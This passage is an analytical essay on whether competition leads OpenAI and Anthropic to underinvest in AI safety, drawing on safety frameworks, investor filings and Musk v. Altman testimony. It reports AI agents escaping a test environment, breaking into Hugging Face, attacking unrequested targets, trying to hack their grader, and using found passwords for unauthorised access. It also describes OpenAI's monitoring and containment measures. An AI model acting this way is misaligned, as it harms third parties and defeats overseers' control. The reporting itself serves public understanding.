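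Accounts from inside the companies differ. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its research relevant to extinction risks, but that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, who had left the company, said he had met resistance when publishing work that drew attention to those risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

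The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that "strategic" papers on generative AI at Google DeepMind had to wait six months before publication. Former researchers there said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described having more freedom to publish, limited mainly by the effort of writing papers. Strauss and colleagues found that public research on generative AI declined at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

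These reports suggest that competition can reduce the public benefit of safety research without reducing the amount that companies spend on it. Staff at self-driving car companies, interviewed for a 2025 study that the essay describes, similarly saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. A company that withholds its findings might spend generously on safety while its rivals pay to make the same discoveries.

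### Testing the models instead

Another approach would be to compare how the companies' models behave in the same safety tests, instead of comparing spending. If competition alone determined how safe a model is, companies in the same market should get roughly similar results. Large, lasting differences would be evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that competition leaves companies no real choice.

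Even if companies differ in how much safety research they do, competition and lawsuits could still reduce it at all of them. If this pressure lowered safety research by a third at every company, their ranking would stay the same, so a ranking cannot show whether this has happened. Companies in the same market also don't all face the same incentives. A company that is behind may take more risks to catch up, and one that sells mainly to businesses loses more when its AI agent fakes a result.

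The meaning of a good score would also depend on the kind of fault being tested. An agent that pretends to have finished a job is a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it, as in Tsoy's model. A low rate of such cheating would be much weaker evidence that a company studies dangers its customers never see. Models may also behave better in tests they recognise than in real use.

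A model's score also would not show how much safety research its developer does. A company may apply its findings more thoroughly to some models than to others, so two of its models could behave very differently.

### When a small share is too small

Even a precise figure for safety spending would not show whether the spending was enough, because nobody knows how much harm the next dollar would prevent. Doubling $300 million of compute a quarter would achieve little if Anthropic's researchers already have more than they can use well, but if they are turning away promising experiments, 6% is too low for anyone who takes the danger seriously.

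Shares can also mislead when budgets grow quickly. Anthropic's total compute spending is quadrupling every year, according to Josh You. If research keeps its share of that total and safety keeps its 6% of research, spending on safety compute will quadruple too. If safety's share instead halved to 3% over a year, spending on safety compute would still double.

The quality of the work is also hard to judge from the totals. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they did count had 17,709 citations in total, so a single omission could hide a large part of a company's influence. The missing paper's citations measure how useful it was to other researchers, but not how much harm it prevented.

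A low figure can have several causes besides competition or lawsuits. There may be too few qualified researchers to hire, or executives may think the danger is small. To tell these causes apart, one would need to know which requests for safety research a company refused and why. The reports about the Superalignment team come closest to providing this information, since they describe leaders turning down requests from a team the company had promised compute, but they do not include the leaders' reasons.

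## What companies promised in writing and what they did when safety was costly

Executives seldom publicly explain why they rejected a request for safety research. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks commit the companies to certain decisions in advance, and both companies have made some of these commitments depend on how careful their rivals are.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

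Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 the company replaced this with rules for two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI may release it once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new route to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

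OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and remains more protective than the rival. The last condition is there "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The clause allowing weaker safeguards still drew objections, and Fortune sought a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

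The reasoning behind the clause works for some dangers but not others. If a rival sells an unprotected model that helps people build weapons, anyone ChatGPT refuses can go to the rival, so OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm than before. But stopping OpenAI's own models from breaking out of a test is just as useful when a rival is careless. The clause applies to both kinds of danger because it covers safeguards for a whole area of capability, such as cybersecurity.

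It also gives the least careful company a lot of influence. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a dangerous model whose safeguards scored 30, OpenAI could lower its own to 31, which would still be more protective, as long as OpenAI itself judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a way that requires no announcement. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards other companies use. A less careful rival could therefore make an ordinary launch look acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause.

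### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, then lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

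The largest change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The newsletter Memorandum reports that a pause now requires Anthropic to be at the frontier of AI development and the risk of catastrophe to be material. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the old commitment was untenable. He argued that the world would not be safer if Anthropic paused alone while less careful companies continued.

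Economic models support part of this argument. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause helps most when the leader makes it, but in Gan's model, any one of the three racing companies could reduce the risk somewhat by holding back alone. The leadership condition is also a practical problem when several companies are nearly level, because each can say it isn't ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defends the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledges that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* agrees that the escape clause was there from the start, but mentions a longtime critic who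 recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Anthropic used an option it had reserved in the text, but it did not do what many people, including some of its own staff, thought it had promised.

Anthropic also added obligations, saying in its announcement that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external reviews of them, and separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. Outsiders can therefore check more of what the company does, although the conditions on a pause make it harder to hold the company to one. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and the July version still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

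Both companies changed their promises before a dangerous model forced them to choose between keeping a promise and falling behind competitors. The promises are therefore a poor benchmark for under-investment, because a company can meet a standard by lowering it. Kaplan cited competition as the reason for lowering one.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards required by its own framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the accusation had legal weight because SB 53, a California law, had come into force in January. The law requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow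 them, and violations can lead to fines of millions of dollars.

The missing safeguards were protections against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous, and had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model.

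The disputed rule appears in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column describes the dangers of High cybersecurity capability, including that a model could escape its controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The next column, which lists the safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company and does not mention autonomy. The safeguards column read alone supports the Midas Project's reading, but the requirement supports OpenAI's if it is read as an answer to the danger beside it. A later table somewhat supports OpenAI's reading, because under long-range autonomy it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has High or Critical capability.

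Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release, and that it could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitute measures and its own experts' judgment.

Even on the stricter reading, OpenAI might have met the requirement without building anything new, because its framework lets it cite a model's inability to act autonomously as one argument that the risk of misalignment is low. The dispute may therefore be partly about whether OpenAI had to make that argument formally before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

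Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company not break the plan or lie about it. Such a law gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A prospectus is useful evidence because shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk. For the same reason, the company's lawyers list many things that may never happen. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. The warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Anthropic acknowledges some of its own people worry about.

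*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. The company added that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Anthropic was warning of a risk and did not say it had happened, but critics describe the same conflict between competition and safety.

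Anthropic's spending commitments would make a slowdown more expensive. The company has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for cloud computing and equipment, and some contracts require minimum payments even if customers buy less than expected. Mills reports that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would lose revenue while most of these payments continued. Competition may have encouraged the company to sign these contracts, but they would now put some pressure on it to keep selling even if its rivals slowed down.

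Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reports that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic presents its unusual governance as consistent with its commitment to "safety and responsibility". Mowshowitz thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. In his view, the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic expects investors to worry more about too much spending on safety than about too little.

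The filing also gives two reasons why more money might not be enough. Anthropic's models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, so the company may become less able to measure how well they are aligned, according to Nolan. On liability, Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and in that situation the threat of lawsuits gives a company too little reason to prevent harm.

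### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

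Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales. Daniela Amodei's remark about holding back a model that customers wanted suggests that the company lost revenue, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Anthropic may have had reasons besides principle for restricting Mythos. It might not have had the computing power to serve every customer, and it has told investors that it previously underestimated how much it needed. If so, it gave up less by restricting the model, because it could not have sold unlimited access anyway. The restriction also earned Anthropic publicity as the maker of a model too powerful to release. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks, the victims might have sued for negligence, and Anthropic's test results would have shown that it knew of the danger.

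The June launch is consistent with a safety motive, since Anthropic added protections before it opened access. It is also consistent with a shortage of computing power that eased by the summer. Anthropic would have acted differently under the two explanations only if it had plenty of spare capacity in April, and outsiders do not know whether it did.

A dispute with the US government is better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose money for a principle. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation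 in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

A shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain why Anthropic accepted that much trouble. The company may have gained some goodwill among its staff and other customers, but it could not have counted on this being worth more than the business it put at risk. However, the dispute was over how a customer may use a finished product, so it is only indirect evidence about how the company funds research.

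### The Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws had escaped the test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.

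OpenAI had been monitoring the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI later tested the protections its products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards in its products but had not applied them to its own research.

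Another problem arose a few weeks later, when OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra that had played no part in the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then restored some of this work under tighter controls |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra |
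| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller-scale training continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

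The framework appears to have influenced this decision. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it first slowed work on Astra, it said the framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But it never halted all development of Astra. It treated the model as possibly Critical for more than three weeks, then confirmed the rating in its post *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by the time the requirement to halt applied, though a critic could answer that OpenAI decided when it applied.

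OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

OpenAI's motives are as hard to separate as Anthropic's. A model that can break out of its test environment threatens OpenAI's own systems, so self-interest alone would be a reason to strengthen containment. OpenAI also faced public scrutiny after the intrusion, and after February's dispute it had reason to expect that outsiders would compare its conduct with its framework, which SB 53 obliged it to follow. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it named the incident as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

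OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The commercial damage seems to have been limited, since Mowshowitz names Astra's quality among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter. OpenAI still competed strongly after a delay of a few weeks, which counts against the idea that no company can slow down without falling behind, though a six-month delay might have hurt it more.

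### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now isolates risky experiments from the internet and its other systems, so that a single failure should not let a model escape. It monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, so experiments that cost $50 million to run would need about $10 million more for monitoring.

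Much of this is a safeguard rather than safety research, although it protects against the company's own experiments rather than against customers. OpenAI also reports progress on the models themselves. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the intrusion, and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its usual protections, while Astra never did. OpenAI could have blocked such attempts without researching why the earlier model made them, but it would have been less likely to prevent them. Still, a good result on a test modelled on one incident does not show how Astra would behave in a different situation.

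The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July and divided the team's duties among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, after the inquiry into the intrusion.

Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two months later it told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that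 the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. Amodei took the incidents more seriously in September, when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face intrusion had happened to it.

### Whether incidents make safety pay

One could take OpenAI's response as evidence that the market corrects itself. An incident embarrasses a company, delays its research and attracts investigators, so the company learns that safety costs less than failure. Suppose executives believe there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that would cost them $1 billion. They would pay up to $10 million a year to prevent it. If an incident at a rival persuades them that the chance is 20%, they would pay up to $200 million a year, even though competition and the law haven't changed.

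This probably describes part of what happened in August. It also suggests that OpenAI had been spending less than was in its own long-run interest, since it adopted expensive protections only after an incident that existing ones might have prevented. Executives may have underestimated the risk, which can cause under-investment even without an externality.

But the incentive depends on visible failures. Companies learn to prevent incidents like the last one, much as medical device makers concentrated on the problems that had led to lawsuits. A model that learns to deceive its testers leaves no victim to complain, unlike an agent that breaks into another company's servers. A company could also respond to an embarrassing incident by blocking the behaviour without finding its cause. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

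As with lawsuits, the incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company could lose. Early incidents could still help prevent a catastrophe if they lead governments or companies to act in time. In this case, the incidents were followed by several proposals for limits that would bind everyone.

### The calls for shared limits

Axios reports that all the frontier companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier in 2026 and adopted "pacing" as a milder word than "pausing". Amodei developed the idea in a September essay, writing that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly building its own successors, and that safety work needed time to keep up. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but he now argued that an extra year or two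 could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. The second needs help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

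The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from the same month, advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests such evaluators would make restraint easier to sustain, but Gan's model predicts the accord will not slow the race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* also suggests the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

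In November, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. A month earlier, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic believes it must race for as long as its rivals are allowed to, which is the trap the economic models describe.

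Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on 30 November. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the measure. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

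Kaplan replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score. A poor measure could therefore change how companies compete without slowing them down.

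None of these proposals commits a company to slowing down while its rivals continue. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that a company that pledges to slow down only if every other frontier company verifiably does the same will never have to, because at least one will refuse. This is a fair criticism of a purely voluntary arrangement, but it may be too pessimistic, since a law would not need every company's consent.

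### Do the companies want relief from competition?

A rule that slows every company could make each of them safer but also protect their profits. David Sacks's objection to antitrust exemptions and Bueno de Mesquita's remark about calls for regulation both reflect this concern.

The two motives predict different kinds of rules. A company that mainly wanted to protect its position would favour licences that newcomers struggle to obtain, or tests that only large companies can afford. Under a capability limit like the one Altman and Brockman propose, the leading company would lose some of its lead if it had to stop at the limit while rivals could keep advancing until they reached it. Such a limit would therefore be a strange way for a leader to shut out competition, unless it also kept rivals from approaching the limit.

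A limit on speed could be more convenient, because it might keep every company where it is. Amodei wants to preserve the United States' lead, and in his November essay he argued that Anthropic influences other companies more when it is ahead. Auditing and evaluation would also burden small companies more than large ones, unless the law exempted the small ones. The details of a proposal are better evidence of its purpose than the warnings that come with it.

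Companies can want relief from competition without wanting to form a cartel. If competition does lower safety spending, a company that cares about safety has good reason to ask for a common rule, and so does one that cares only about avoiding a disaster that would destroy its business. Executives at both companies say that acting alone is not enough, so their calls for shared limits support the claim that competition matters. Those calls are weaker evidence that either company has done all it could alone. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training for two weeks in August without waiting for anyone else.

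Amodei also argues that competition can raise safety standards. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers until its rivals copy it. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, but the mechanism is plausible where rivals can see the practice and researchers care about it. It would do less for a safety project that a company keeps secret. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real".

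### Are the warnings marketing?

A more cynical view is that companies exaggerate the danger of AI for commercial gain. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this view. In the first, companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem capable, since an AI that could kill everyone must also be clever enough to run an office. In the second, they talk about extinction to distract people from present harms, such as plagiarism. In the third, they want the public to think AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, because governments may then reserve it for a few large ones.

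Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, rejects all three. Researchers with no stake in the companies share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Some executives also held these views long before they had products to sell. Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. Alexander also argues that warning people about one's own product would be a very foolish scheme.

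The first two replies are good evidence that the belief is sincere, but people can use sincere beliefs to sell things. The replies also don't explain why a company issues a particular warning on a particular day. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, for instance, may have been both a real precaution and excellent publicity. In the Tech Trenches article, a severe critic of Anthropic writes that he cannot prove that the company times its warnings to raise its valuation.

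Anthropic's prospectus is a partial test of whether warnings of extinction are mainly meant to impress investors. If they were, one would expect them to be most prominent in a document written to sell shares. The prospectus's warnings are extraordinary compared with those of other companies, but Mowshowitz found them muted compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Securities lawyers may have influenced the wording more than marketing staff did, since they would insist on mentioning the danger but discourage dramatic language.

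A company may not act on safety concerns that some of its leaders sincerely hold. In 2017, Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives ideas for avoiding a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI companies. According to Hedley's account in the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

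## Testimony, lawsuits and internal papers about OpenAI

Hedley gave his account to a magazine, so nobody cross-examined him. Other former OpenAI insiders have testified about the company under oath, and dozens of plaintiffs now accuse it in court of ignoring danger.

Court findings are the strongest legal evidence because a judge or jury has heard both sides, but they cover only the questions the court had to answer. Sworn testimony comes next, since a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side's lawyers can question the witness. Documents from discovery usually rank below testimony because each side's lawyers choose which ones to show, although a message written on the day can be more reliable than a witness's memory three years later. Allegations in a complaint are the weakest. Lawyers may make them "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff thinks they are true but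 has no direct knowledge.

### Sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, sued the company in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and Musk's lawyers called several witnesses who had worked on safety at OpenAI or overseen it.

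Rosie Campbell was on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. In late 2024 she learned that the company was dissolving her team. It also closed the Superalignment team that year. OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without such work.

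Campbell's testimony is good evidence that the teams closed and that their members could not all continue their work elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about spending, because a company can close a team and fund similar research in another department. She was also describing the results of decisions that other people made.

OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI requires massive computing power, such as the company gets through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products need it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Both sides had a point, because teams at OpenAI differed in how much computing power their work required. Campbell's team worried about a few companies gaining too much power, and studying that requires people more than chips. The Superalignment team needed chips and complained that it could not get enough.

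Campbell also testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Since Microsoft made the release, the episode shows that OpenAI's review did not reliably bind its largest commercial partner, but not that OpenAI's executives chose to skip the review. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

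Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described an attempt within the company to avoid the same kind of review. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). On her account, Altman claimed the lawyers' approval without having it, and the lawyers had not put legal considerations ahead of safety. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a possible motive to criticise him, although she risked a perjury charge if she lied.

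### What the board knew

Tasha McCauley joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in November 2018 and resigned five years later, after the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. In her video deposition, she said she was at first "cautiously optimistic" because the organisation's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and she testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman.

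McCauley said the directors' concerns included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board had meaningful control over the business when the stakes for safety were about to rise. A board in that position might approve too small a safety budget even if it did not prefer profit to safety, because it would not know what it was turning down. Critics usually allege a different failing, that directors know the danger and discount it.

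David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about how nonprofit boards should behave. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was necessary. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion helps judge the conduct if it happened, but he did not witness it. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour.

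The cross-examination of Schizer came closest to addressing funding. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had even more money if the board had done its job. With a stake that large, OpenAI's parent could pay for a great deal of safety research, but the estimate doesn't show how much it does pay for.

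Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman made a similar argument when he testified. He rejected the accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and said a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued Musk had accepted the idea of a for-profit company while he expected to control it. That is a reason to doubt Musk's motives, but it has less bearing on Campbell, McCauley and Murati, who had their own reasons for what they said.

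### What the court decided

The trial ended on 18 May without a finding about safety. The nine jurors took less than two hours to conclude unanimously that Musk had filed his claims too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reports.

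The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI won the case, but the verdict does not vindicate its safety record. The jurors never had to say whether they believed the former insiders, so those accounts remain sworn testimony that no court has accepted or rejected.

### Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes

A month before the trial testimony, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. They had reviewed memos compiled by Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of documents that included Dario Amodei's private notes from his time at the company. They also interviewed more than 100 people, Farrow wrote in a thread quoted by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. These papers resemble documents produced in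 discovery, except that no court compelled the release of the rest of the file and only the magazine has seen them in full.

One of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of behaviour he attributed to Altman, and the first item is "Lying", according to Tech Brew. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". These judgments of character matter for safety research mainly because they support McCauley's testimony that the board could not rely on what it heard.

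The notes about Microsoft's 2019 investment are more directly relevant to competition. Amodei had pushed for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, under which the company would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and would give that rival its resources. The clause was his main safety demand during the negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had gained the power to veto such a merger.

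In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a race becomes more dangerous the more each competitor minds losing to another. A company that planned to help the winner would have little reason to cut its safety work to finish first. If Amodei's notes are accurate, OpenAI gave an investor the power to block its main protection against racing in return for money to grow. It would have made that choice about competition years before ChatGPT created a mass market for chatbots.

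The New Yorker also reported that the Superalignment team received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%. That would be the equivalent of about 1,000 to 2,000 H100 chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total at the end of 2023. If the promise covered safety work across the company, as OpenAI maintains, keeping it would have required other teams to use nine to 19 times as much computing power on safety as the Superalignment team did.

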